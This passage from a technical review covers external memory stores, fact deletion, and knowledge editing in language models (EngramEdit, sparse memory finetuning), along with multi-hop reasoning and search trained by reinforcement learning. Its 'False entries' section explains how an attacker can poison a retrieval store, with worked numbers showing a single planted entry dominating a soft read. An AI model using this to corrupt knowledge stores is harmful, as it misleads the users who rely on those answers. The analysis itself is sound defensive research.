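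One suggested remedy is to delete every entry whose vector lies within a certain distance of the deleted one. This would remove the seat-of-government entry, but it could also remove the largest-city entry, which nobody asked to delete. Another is to store alternative names as pointers to a single record, so that one change applies to all of them. That would fix the "A. Berg" entry in the earlier example, but not the mother-in-law entry, because it records a separate fact.

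Copies of a fact are harder to find in a store like that of Feldman and colleagues, which has a separate entry for every mention and no readable keys. In the TOFU test, the researchers knew which entries came from the deleted authors. But an administrator removing one fact about a real person would have to search for all its copies by meaning, and could miss some.

### Facts that other entries imply

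A deleted fact may also follow from correct entries that remain in the store. Suppose Anna Berg asks for her husband's name to be removed, and an administrator deletes the spouse triples in both directions. If the store still contains (Anna Berg, mother-in-law, Greta Roth) and (Greta Roth, only child, Paul Roth), two lookups can recover his name. To prevent this, the administrator would have to delete at least one fact from every such chain, possibly including facts about Greta that are unrelated to the request.

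Neither test measures this risk. TOFU removes everything about an author at once, so few clues remain, and Raeesi and Roed asked only about single facts. The small models in these experiments would probably have missed many such chains anyway. A more capable model would find more of them, so a deletion that protects Anna's privacy with one model could fail when that model is replaced by a better one.

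### When the store and the weights disagree

An ordinary model with retrieval may have learned the old fact in training, so it may still give that fact after the stored entry is edited. When Longpre and colleagues swapped the answers in retrieved passages in 2021, models often gave the answer they had learned in training. The leading models that Jeripity Venkata tested in 2026 nearly always followed the prompt, though its wording could still change this.

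In those tests, a sentence in the prompt directly answered the question, but many conflicts are less obvious. If a prompt says that Anna's husband is Paul Roth and the question is about her mother-in-law, no sentence directly contradicts the model's learned answer, Eva Lind. The model has to infer that the new fact makes its old answer unreliable. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of LLaMA with the new fact in the prompt, it gave the old answer in 11%, declined to answer in 71% and produced something else in 18%. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, gave the old answer in 32%. The new fact often disrupted the old answer without leading the model to the correct one.

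The system that Lu and colleagues built settles the conflict with an explicit rule. It combines a frozen language model with two learned memories, which were trained to imitate the results of a nearest-neighbour search. A small router sets how much each of the three contributes to each token. Separately, a store holds questions with their answers, and the system uses it in three steps:

1. Compare the new question with the stored ones, by both vector similarity and shared words, and take the closest.
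2. Estimate the probability that the stored answer is correct. This gate considers how close the match is, how far ahead it is of the runner-up, and how likely the rest of the system thinks the stored answer is.
3. If the probability is high enough, give the stored answer a weight of 0.8. Otherwise, ignore the store.

A store weight above 0.5 guarantees that an accepted answer wins. In the earlier kNN-LM example, the store's weight of 0.25 was too low for the new answer to outweigh the old one. With a weight of 0.8, the new answer would get a probability of 0.81 and the old one 0.18.

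This works only if the store stays outside the router. When Lu and colleagues made the store a fourth source for the router to weigh, it raised scores on three sets of questions by only 0.75 to 1.23 points, compared with 7.87 to 8.86 points when it was separate. The router had trained while the store was empty or nearly so, and had learned to ignore it. Any system that learns how much weight to give a store could also learn to ignore it if the store is filled only after training.

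The complete system raised the average score on five sets of questions from 32.1 to 37.1 with Mistral 7B and from 33.2 to 36.8 with Llama 3.1 8B. For these tests, the store held questions and answers from the training data, so some of the gain may come from test questions that closely resemble stored ones. The nearly perfect results on new facts are also limited, because the questions were worded exactly like the stored ones. With a looser match, the gate might reject a correct update because the rest of the system assigns it a low probability. Deleting an entry only restores the answer that the language model and the learned memories would have given without it.

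A failed lookup is easier to handle in a limited memory model, because a program can detect the "unknown" and stop the answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary retrieval models tend to answer from their internal knowledge when a lookup fails.

### False entries

A model that follows its store will also follow a false entry. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, leading models followed false sentences about 98–99% of the time, so an attacker could expect roughly the same success rate once a false statement reaches the prompt. Getting it there may not be difficult if the store draws on web pages or wikis that anyone can edit. The attacker needs a passage that resembles the question closely enough for the search to return it.

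In a soft read, a single entry can dominate the result. The three-entry memory described at the start returned about 11.5 for the query $(2,0)$. If an attacker adds a fourth entry with the key $(3,0)$ and the value 100, its dot product with the query is 6, against 2 for the best genuine entry. The false entry gets a share of about 0.98, which raises the output to 98.2. Scaling all keys to the same length prevents the attacker from using a longer key. The most effective false key is then the genuine key $(1,0)$, which gives an output of 52.6, but adding ten copies of that false entry raises the output to about 91. Copies don't affect systems that return only the closest entry, but a single false entry slightly closer to the query than the true one replaces the answer completely.

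Separating facts from weights more fully makes this problem worse in one way. An ordinary model whose weights store who Anna's husband is could at least detect an entry that contradicts them. A limited memory model has learned to copy what it receives, and its weights may hold nothing to compare the entry with. The gate of Lu and colleagues does compare entries with the weights, but a disagreement can mean either that the entry is false or that it makes a needed correction. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as who wrote the entry, when, and whether independent sources agree.

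An external store can record the source of each fact, which ordinary weights can't. Feldman and colleagues link every entry to the document it came from, and Lu and colleagues save a source record with each answer. If someone discovers that a source is unreliable, they can find and remove every entry that came from it, including false ones nobody has noticed yet.

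## Can facts in a learned memory table be edited?

The rows of a table like Engram's belong to short phrases, not facts, so there is no single row to correct when a fact changes. Suppose someone edits the rows the model reads at "the employer of Anna Berg" so that it names a new company. The model reads some rows that the edit didn't change when it processes "the company that employs Anna Berg", so it may still give the old answer. It also reads the same edited rows at her name in "the birthplace of Anna Berg", so the edit could affect that answer even though her birthplace hasn't changed.

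Unrelated phrases can also share a row, a problem that *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes in the phrase table of a model called LongCat. Changing the row for one phrase then changes it for the others.

### How ROME and MEMIT edit ordinary weights

ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), both by Kevin Meng and colleagues, are the usual points of comparison. They treat the second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a key-value memory. The key $k$ is the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the output $Wk$. ROME first keeps all the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find an output $v^*$ that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v^*$:

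$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Here $C$ summarises the inputs the layer usually receives, and its inverse reduces the effect of the change on common inputs. Without that correction, any other input $k'$ would receive a fraction $(k\cdot k')/(k\cdot k)$ of the change. For example, if $k=(2,0)$ and $k'=(1,3)$, the second input would receive half of it. MEMIT writes many facts at once, using least squares to balance the new outputs against the old ones it should preserve.

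An edit to a memory table can affect only text for which the model reads the edited rows, whereas an edit to a weight matrix can affect any text, because all text passes through that matrix.

### Spreading one edit over several phrases

*EngramEdit*, published in October 2026, adapts this approach to LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in a table for phrases of two, three and four tokens. It makes an edit in three steps:

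1. The model writes four more phrasings of the fact, varying the words just before the subject's name.
2. With all the weights fixed, gradient descent finds a single vector $\delta$ that makes the model predict the new answer in every phrasing when it is added to the memory's output at the end of the name. A penalty discourages changes to how the model would continue "Anna Berg is a".
3. A least-squares calculation finds changes to the individual phrases' vectors that add up to roughly $\delta$ in every phrasing.

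For the third step, let $A$ be a grid with a line for each phrasing and a column for each phrase, containing 1 where the phrasing reads that phrase's vector and 0 elsewhere. $B$ holds the change that each phrasing needs, and $U$ the changes to be found. The method minimises

$$\lVert AU-B\rVert^2+\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

and the solution is

$$U=(A^{\top}A+\Lambda)^{-1}A^{\top}B$$

where $\Lambda$ has the penalties $\lambda_j$ on its diagonal. Short phrases and phrases that are common in Wikipedia get larger penalties, since unrelated text is more likely to read them.

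Take the two phrasings about Anna Berg's employer, treat each word as one token, and ignore four-token phrases. Suppose each vector is a single number and the memory's output has to rise by 10. Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}10\\10\end{pmatrix}$$

With the paper's settings, a two-token phrase absent from the Wikipedia sample has a penalty of 0.41, and a three-token one has a penalty of 0.11. The last column shows what would happen if all three penalties were 0.11.

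| Phrase | Phrasings that read it | Change | Change with equal penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | Both | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| of Anna Berg | First | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| employs Anna Berg | Second | 6.1 | 3.2 |

Each phrasing gets a total change of 9.3, close to the 10 it needs. The larger penalty moves much of the change from the shared phrase to the two specific ones, which protects other text about Anna Berg but also weakens the edit in new phrasings. For example, "Where does Anna Berg work?" contains only the shared phrase, so it gets a change of 3.3 instead of 6.4. Generating more phrasings in the first step helps offset this.

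But "the birthplace of Anna Berg" gets the full 9.3. The table returns the same change for this phrase as for the question about her employer, so the backbone has to use the change when answering about her employer and keep it from affecting the answer about her birthplace.

The method stores its changes separately from the trained table, keyed by the exact phrase, and adds them to the table's output whenever that phrase appears. This avoids hash collisions. The edits therefore form a small external store of corrections, and removing them requires no retraining.

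### How well the edits work

The main test, CounterFact, replaces true facts with false ones. For example, it changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The table gives success rates in per cent after 2,000 edits. MoEEdit applies the approach of ROME and MEMIT to a mixture-of-experts model. "Plain training" means gradient descent on the vectors of the phrases that end at the subject's name.

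| Method | Edited prompts | New paraphrases | Facts about other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Plain training | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Plain training, extra phrasings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit, no extra phrasings | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

The main comparison in the paper sets EngramEdit's 97.0% on paraphrases against 67.1% for the best baseline, but the baselines saw only the original wording. With the same extra phrasings, plain training reached 90.7%, so most of that lead comes from covering more phrases. (MoEEdit got worse with them, falling to 59.8%.)

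The least-squares step matters more on ZsRE, a set of factual questions. EngramEdit scored 97.3% on the edited questions and 93.7% on paraphrases, while plain training with extra phrasings scored 67.2% and 64.2%. Solving for each phrasing separately, instead of jointly, lowered EngramEdit's score on the edited questions to 57.4%. After the edits, the model gave wrong answers to about one in eight of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly.

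These tests are lenient in two ways. On CounterFact, an edit counts as a success if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would say something else. The facts checked for unwanted changes are also all about other people and things, so the scores don't show whether changing Anna Berg's employer would also change the model's answer about her birthplace, which is the kind of error this method seems most likely to make.

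Most of the failures in the tests came from how phrases select vectors. For about 2% of the new paraphrases, the model looked up none of the phrases edited for that fact, and these cases account for half of the paraphrase failures. When an edit spoiled an answer about another subject, the model had usually looked up a phrase edited for an unrelated fact.

The model still works fairly well after many edits. After 5,000, it kept over 96% of its average score on six general language tasks, though each was tested with only 100 examples. Of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompts, 48 were to facts that shared an edited phrase with another fact, even though only 8.7% of the edited facts did. When two facts require different changes to the same vector, no single change can be exactly right for both.

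The model answered about 6% of the multi-hop questions in *EngramEdit*'s third benchmark, MQuAKE, correctly when it had to answer immediately, and about 25% when it could write out its reasoning. The best baseline reached 8.5% with written reasoning. When the model writes an intermediate answer, it adds a new name to the text and can then read any edits stored under that name. But accuracy with written reasoning still fell from 37% on two-hop questions to 15% on four-hop questions.

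The edits override old facts without deleting them. When the researchers switched off only the changes for a given fact, which averaged fewer than five vectors, the model again ranked the old answer above the new one on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where the edit had worked. This makes mistaken edits easier to undo, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted their personal details removed.

### One user's facts as table rows

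*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) adds facts that the model never learned, such as the name of a user's doctor. Li trained four small Engram models, with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters, because DeepSeek had not released any trained ones. To store "My favorite spice is cumin", the system finds the 16 or so rows that the model reads at the end of "My favorite spice is" and optimises their values until the model predicts "cumin". When a user sends a request, the server writes that user's rows into the table, runs the model and then restores the original rows. A hundred facts take up 88 KB, compared with 14.2 MB for a LoRA trained for the same user.

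The rows had almost no effect on unrelated text, while the LoRAs more than tripled the loss on it. Li reports a ratio of about 33,000 between the two effects, which is so large mainly because the divisor is close to zero. The LoRAs also trained for 1,500 steps on each fact, and gentler training would presumably have done less damage. Still, the methods differ in kind, because a LoRA changes matrices that all text passes through, whereas Li's edit left the model's internal vectors exactly the same everywhere before the end of the stored phrase.

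Li's edits depend more on wording than those of *EngramEdit*, which changes the vectors read at the subject's name. Most questions about a person include their name, but "I love the spice" ends differently from "My favorite spice is", so a fact stored under one phrase can't be looked up with the other. Storing each fact under several expected phrasings raised accuracy on reworded prompts to 96.9%, against 75% for the best retrieval system tested. However, someone has to predict those phrasings. The test also had only 64 prompts. On prompts with the original wording, retrieval was nearly perfect, while the edited table got 68% right.

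The wording also causes conflicts between different users' facts. Two people's favourite spices would use the same rows, so the later write would replace the earlier one, although Li writes in the summary that different users' facts land in different rows. The server prevents this overwriting by keeping a separate set of rows for each user.

Facts belonging to the same user also interfere with each other. With 1,000 facts in the table at once, the model's top answer was right only 35% of the time, and larger models did no better. When Li wrote each fact separately, the model recalled at least 98% of them correctly. The table therefore had enough room for the facts, and the errors came from having many edited rows active together.

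The stored facts don't combine on their own. Li stored pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the doctor works. The model recalled 99.2% of the single facts but correctly answered only 12.9% of the questions that needed both. When the question ended in the same words as the second fact, accuracy was 90.6%, because the lookup matched that fact directly.

To supply the missing skill, Li added one LoRA shared by all users and trained on other people's facts. Accuracy on indirect questions rose to 44%, compared with 6% for a separate LoRA per user. But the shared LoRA raised the loss on unrelated text by about half, so the complete system no longer leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. Retrieval combined with the same shared LoRA reached 54% accuracy on indirect questions.

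Li also reports that the edited table overtakes retrieval without the shared LoRA once there are more than about 100 facts. That comparison favours the table, because the retrieval system had to search up to 1,000 facts, most of them about other users, while the table held only the 34 facts about the relevant user. A real retrieval system could restrict its search to one user too.

### Training only the relevant rows

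A developer can finetune the model by continuing to train it on new text, rather than solving for each edit. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages old abilities. With a memory table, the developer can limit this damage by training a few rows and freezing everything else.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a product-key table of a million slots. Training every slot that the new text read still caused forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or other general tasks. They therefore ranked the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

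$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the model reads slot $i$ on the current batch of text, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. Suppose one slot accounts for 5% of the current reads and is read in 900 of 1,000 ordinary batches, while another accounts for 2% and is read in only four. Their scores are about 0.005 and 0.106, so the second slot ranks higher. Only the 500 highest-scoring slots change at each step.

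The model then learned 1,000 quiz facts one after another. Its F1 on Natural Questions, which tests older knowledge, fell by 11%. With a LoRA it fell by 71%, and with full finetuning, which changes all the weights, by 89%. Each method used the optimiser that worked best for it, but the advantage remained when all of them used the same one.

In the same experiment, Lin and colleagues typically found 100 to 500 slots that the model read for every rewording of a fact and for the question about it. This suggests that a single fact is spread across many slots rather than stored as a separate record, though training as few as 25 slots was enough for the model to learn some facts.

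Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable trade-off in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions.

| Method | Medical questions (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
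| Selected memory rows | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full finetuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

The memory model forgot very little but learned only about half as much as the others. The researchers didn't test whether a LoRA stopped at the same 2.5-point gain would have forgotten as little. The result in the table uses their own rule for choosing rows. With the TF-IDF rule, the gain on medical questions was only 0.2 points. In their earlier paper, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), the better rule depended on which facts the model was learning.

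### Seven languages in a phrase table

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) reports a harder test on the phrase table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, from Northern Sami to Amharic. In one version, Wu trained only the table rows that the model looked up for each language's examples. In another, Wu kept training a single LoRA, and in a third, Wu trained a new LoRA for each language and merged it into the weights.

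Wu gave each version the same mathematics and code problems before and after training and measured how far the final hidden states had moved relative to their original size.

| | Table rows only | One LoRA | Merged LoRAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hidden states, mathematics | 26% | 97% | 64% |
| Change in hidden states, code | 15% | 39% | 35% |
| Mathematics problems solved (71 of 128 before) | 68 | 32 | 94 |
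| Correct inflections after all seven languages | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Rise in loss on earlier languages | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

With the table, the change on mathematics reached 25% after the first language and then stayed about the same, because later updates largely cancelled earlier ones. With a single LoRA, the change roughly doubled over the seven languages.

However, a large change in hidden states isn't necessarily harmful. The merged LoRAs changed them by 64%, yet the model solved 23 more mathematics problems than before. Much of this gain came from formatting, since the scoring program could read more of the model's final answers. The results support Wu's claim that training only the table disturbs the original model least, but they are weaker evidence that it preserves abilities best.

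The table also learned the hardest languages poorly. Right after training on Northern Sami, it inflected 13 of 64 test words correctly, compared with 32 and 31 for the two LoRA versions. For Navajo, the figures were 6, 23 and 23. Although the backbone was frozen, the languages interfered with one another as much as they did in a single LoRA. Wu attributes this to shared rows. Every training example used the same chat format, so training on each language rewrote the rows for those phrases, including the ones the model reads just before it answers.

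### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that training only the memory table does little harm to what the model already knew. Their results differ on how well the model learns and retains new material, which could be due to several differences between the experiments.

The interference most likely comes from the choice of rows. Lin and colleagues froze the rows that the model often reads when processing ordinary text, which should include those for common formatting. Wu trained every row that the model read when processing the examples, much like the version that Lin and colleagues found caused more forgetting. Wu suggests keeping the shared format rows fixed, which might remove much of the interference. It could also weaken learning further if those rows stored part of what the model had learned.

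The material also differed. Quiz facts concern particular names that appear in both the training text and the question, whereas inflection is a set of rules, which Wu tested on words that weren't in the training data. In a phrase table, the only obvious place for a rule that applies to thousands of unseen words is in rows that many of them share. In a product-key table, the choice of slots depends on the hidden state, so different words that play the same role can lead to the same slot.

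The training settings may also have limited the phrase table's performance. Wu used the same learning rate for all three versions, though a table row changes only when an example reads it. The LoRAs also had far more trainable parameters, 2.79 billion against about 16 million table values per language. The main experiment used one order of languages and one random seed. In a check on Llama 3 8B with a newly added, empty table, mathematics representations changed by only 5%. Performance on the earlier languages fell less than with a single LoRA but more than with merged LoRAs.

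Wu points out that a developer can inspect the changed rows and restore earlier versions of them. Restoring a saved copy of the table undoes everything written since, but removing only the third language would be much harder because the four languages learned after it changed some of the same rows.

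## Does looking facts up help a model reason in several steps?

When Li stored users' facts as table rows, the model could recall nearly every fact individually but could seldom answer a question that needed two facts. Looking facts up could help with such questions by supplying facts the model doesn't know and by making facts easier to combine. It clearly helps supply missing facts. Models also combine facts in the prompt much better than facts in their weights, but much of that advantage disappears when they can write out their reasoning before answering.

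### Two facts from separate documents

To test on its own how well models combine facts, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four language models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts. The two facts in a pair, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", never appeared in the same document. The researchers then asked the models, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" For 450 of the 693 pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs.

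The models recalled the individual facts almost perfectly. They also did well on questions that combined these facts when they could first write out the linking fact, that Russ is married to Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The order of a transformer's layers could explain some wrong answers, but not a complete failure. To answer without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace. If training spread the facts evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the higher ones, and accuracy stayed at chance.

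Llama 3 8B combined facts in easier conditions. It answered some questions immediately when both facts had appeared in the same training document, though it may simply have learned to associate Russ with Showing. It also succeeded when both facts were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs, where training could not have created that kind of association.

Models can also combine an invented fact with a real one. For instance, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, the model had to name the creator of her favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right without writing anything first. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it succeeded on roughly 30% of the questions for which it knew both facts.

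### Why a learned fact is hard to build on

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in how the model represents the linking name. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, but the next lookup needs "Hay" as an input, and the network may represent the two quite differently. If the model writes the name down, it then reads the name as an ordinary input.

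Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea with changes to real facts. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. For the model to name her country's head of state, the phrase "Lena Hart's country of citizenship" should put it in a similar internal state to the word "Japan". But in the layer where the next lookup finishes reading the country, the state was closer to the new answer than to the old one in only 38% of questions.

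Shi then replaced that state with the one the original model produces when given "This is about Japan". This change alone raised one model's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Inserting an unrelated entity instead gave at most 20%. The second lookup therefore still worked, and the problem was its input.

Shi's remedy adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{read}}=\frac{\lVert h-e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}$$

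Here $h$ is the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "Lena Hart's country of citizenship", and $e$ is the original model's state when it processes "Japan". A second term keeps the states for other people from changing. Across three models, accuracy on questions that build on a new fact rose from 30% to between 62% and 71%. The same models scored 51–54% on equivalent questions about facts from their original training. Each edited case had its own LoRA, so the result doesn't show that the method would work for thousands of facts at once.

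A model's original training text also affects how well it can combine facts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of the people also appeared in text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best mixture of text, the model correctly answered 76% of new combined questions about these people. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, it correctly answered 1%, even though it could recall 82% of the individual facts about them. Combined text helped when it left out the friend's name, presumably because the model then had to work out who the friend was. Text that always named the friend didn't help on its own.

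Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, changed the network instead. Their design runs the same layers twice and passes the name that links the two facts to the second run as if it were an input word. Two of its three versions answered questions about unpractised links almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When the researchers trained the network to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts.

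### Newer models do better

These experiments used small models or facts added by fine-tuning, but the largest current models can chain many of the facts they learned in ordinary training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models answer questions without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). One example asked which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Few documents would contain the answer to such an unusual question, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%.

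Gemini's scores include a boost from filler text. Its two-hop score rose from 46% to 60% when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, which contain no useful information. The extra tokens apparently let the model do more computation before answering.

In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five hops without written reasoning, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question ended with an airport named after an inventor, and Subramani lengthened the chain by describing the starting point less directly. Astra was right 100% of the time when the question named the airport's city and 70% when it described the city by its river. Accuracy fell to 62% when the question identified the river by a town on it, and to 20% when it identified the town as Einstein's birthplace. This was an informal test of 24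 prompts, but *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also found a clear improvement on chained lookups in a suite of 37 benchmarks.

Subramani suspects that Astra does well because it passes information through the same layers more than once. A fact stored in an early layer would then still be available for a later reasoning step. This is plausible, but no experiment has compared Astra with an otherwise identical model that lacks the loop.

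Training scale probably matters too. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50% on a very simple two-hop question about birth years. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

### Facts in the prompt compared with facts in the weights

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *ImplicitHop*. They built chains of Wikidata facts and tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it had learned. In another condition, they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with 16 similar chains. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

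Three leading open models correctly answered 37–64% of two-hop questions when they had to recall the facts from their weights, and 100% when the facts were in the prompt. On four-hop questions, none exceeded 12% from the weights, while the best reached 81% with the facts in the prompt. On six-hop questions, even the best model answered only 29% correctly with the facts in the prompt.

The models did worse still on random networks of 50 to 60 nodes. When the prompt listed every link, they correctly named a neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time. Finding a node two links away is harder here than following one chain, because the model also has to rule out nodes linked directly to the given node.

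Retrieving the needed facts into the prompt supplies facts a model lacks and also helps it combine them. If a developer trains a new fact into the weights instead, the model may repeat the fact but still draw conclusions from the old one. However, most current models can write out their reasoning, which turns a remembered fact into text that the model can read. So when a model already knows the facts, retrieval improves its reasoning much less than tests without written reasoning suggest.

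### Why matching the next word isn't enough

Retrieval can help a model combine facts in this way only if the model reads them, but a kNN-LM's store affects only the output. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) added such stores to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews, and the other 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks.

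The stores improved perplexity on matching text. The general store lowered Llama 3's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 9.70 to 9.32. It also helped on many tests that Geng and colleagues call memory-intensive, such as judging whether a review is positive. Most of these gains were small, and Llama 3 lost nine points on one test. On reasoning tests, the store usually made the models slightly worse. Llama 2 fell from 14.8% to 12.1% on school mathematics problems, and Llama 3 fell from 25.1 to 24.5 on HotpotQA.

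Two examples show why retrieving text to predict the next word is poorly suited to reasoning. One question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The language model alone correctly named Don S. Davis. The store found passages in which the next word was the name of someone from *Stargate*, and the combined system answered "Michael Shanks". Another question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked for the total. The store retrieved text such as "with a total completion time of", followed by 10, and the system changed its correct answer of 11 to 10.

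The keys come from a model trained to predict the next word, so two keys are close if their texts are likely to continue in a similar way, such as with an actor's name or a number. The right continuation of a reasoning question depends on a condition or a sum unrelated to the retrieved passage. Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that learning which contexts are similar may be easier than predicting the next word. That may be true for ordinary text, but in a reasoning question the model still has to check the condition or compute the sum after it finds a similar context.

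Geng and colleagues also tested perfect retrieval by building stores from the test questions and their answers. Llama 3 rose from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA, from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions and from 55.8 to 95.6 on a multiple-choice science test. They take the remaining errors as evidence of a limit on reasoning. But the model doesn't need to combine facts when the store contains the final answer, so the errors may come more from how the system mixes the two predictions.

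The researchers considered only store weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the main experiments. As with the edited kNN-LM store described earlier, weights this low can leave a confident wrong answer ahead even when every neighbour supports the right one. If the perfect-retrieval test used similar weights, many errors would be unavoidable. A higher weight wouldn't help the ordinary store, however. When the researchers tuned the weight on examples from HotpotQA and the science test, the best value was close to zero.

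The general store was also small. Only about 140 million of its tokens came from Wikipedia articles, compared with four billion in Borgeaud and colleagues' Wikipedia store, so it probably lacked many of the answers. Later designs for retrieval at the output get the extra prediction from a different source. ResMem, for example, learns from a teacher model that reads the retrieved passages, so any combining of information can happen inside the teacher.

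### Why one search is often not enough

A system that puts retrieved text in the prompt still has to find the right passages. Suppose someone asks, "Who founded the company that employs Anna Berg's husband?" The facts needed to answer are spread over three passages in the store.

| Search | Passage found | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg's husband | Anna Berg married Paul Roth in 2015. | Paul Roth |
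| Paul Roth's employer | Paul Roth is an engineer at Norvik Marine. | Norvik Marine |
| Founder of Norvik Marine | Ida Holm founded Norvik Marine in 1988. | Ida Holm |

A single search with the original question would probably find the marriage, because the passage names Anna Berg. It has little reason to rank Ida Holm's passage above those about thousands of other founders. The system can't write a good query for the company until it has Paul Roth's name. (A graph search could follow the links from Anna Berg in one go, provided that the graph contains them.)

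Errors also accumulate. If each search has an 80% chance of finding the right passage, all three succeed only about 51% of the time.

Some difficult questions give several clues about the same thing instead of a chain of steps. A question might describe a researcher by a birthplace, a former employer and the subject of a thesis. The system can search for all the clues at once and then look for a person who fits them, so it doesn't always need one answer before forming the next query.

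### Training a model to search

In interleaved retrieval, a model alternates between reasoning and searching. It writes what it needs to find out, searches for it, and uses the results to choose its next step. According to *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025), early systems such as IRCoT and ReAct used prompt instructions to make models do this. Toolformer and Self-RAG trained them on examples of when and how to search, but good examples are hard to collect in large numbers.

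*Search-R1* (2025) and *ReSearch* (2025) instead train the model by reinforcement learning, so they don't need examples of good searches. *ReSearch* uses a method called GRPO, which compares the scores of several attempts by the model at the same question. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25. The correct attempts are 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, so training makes the choices in the correct attempts, including their search queries, more likely.

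*Search-R1* reports average relative gains of 41% for one model and 20% for another over retrieval baselines with the same retriever, training data and starting model. A 41% relative gain would raise a score of 30% to about 42%. The gains show that training a model to search is worthwhile, but they don't separate the effect of better queries from the effect of better reasoning over the results.

Rewarding only the final answer gives a model no credit for useful searches in a failed attempt. *PROGRESS* (2026) adds a reward for queries that cover more of what the question needs. It reports 5% higher exact-match accuracy than Search-R1 on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset whose questions each need two to four facts.

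Under the standard test conditions, as *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, the model gets five turns and needs one of them to answer. A four-hop question that takes one turn per hop would use the other four, so a single failed search could leave the model too few turns to finish.

### Finding the whole chain on MuSiQue

*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) measures how often a system finds every passage a question needs. Its small retriever learns from the situations its own earlier searches create, so it practices continuing after a poor result. On MuSiQue, it found 73.5% of the needed passages within the top five, but found every needed passage for only 49.3% of questions.

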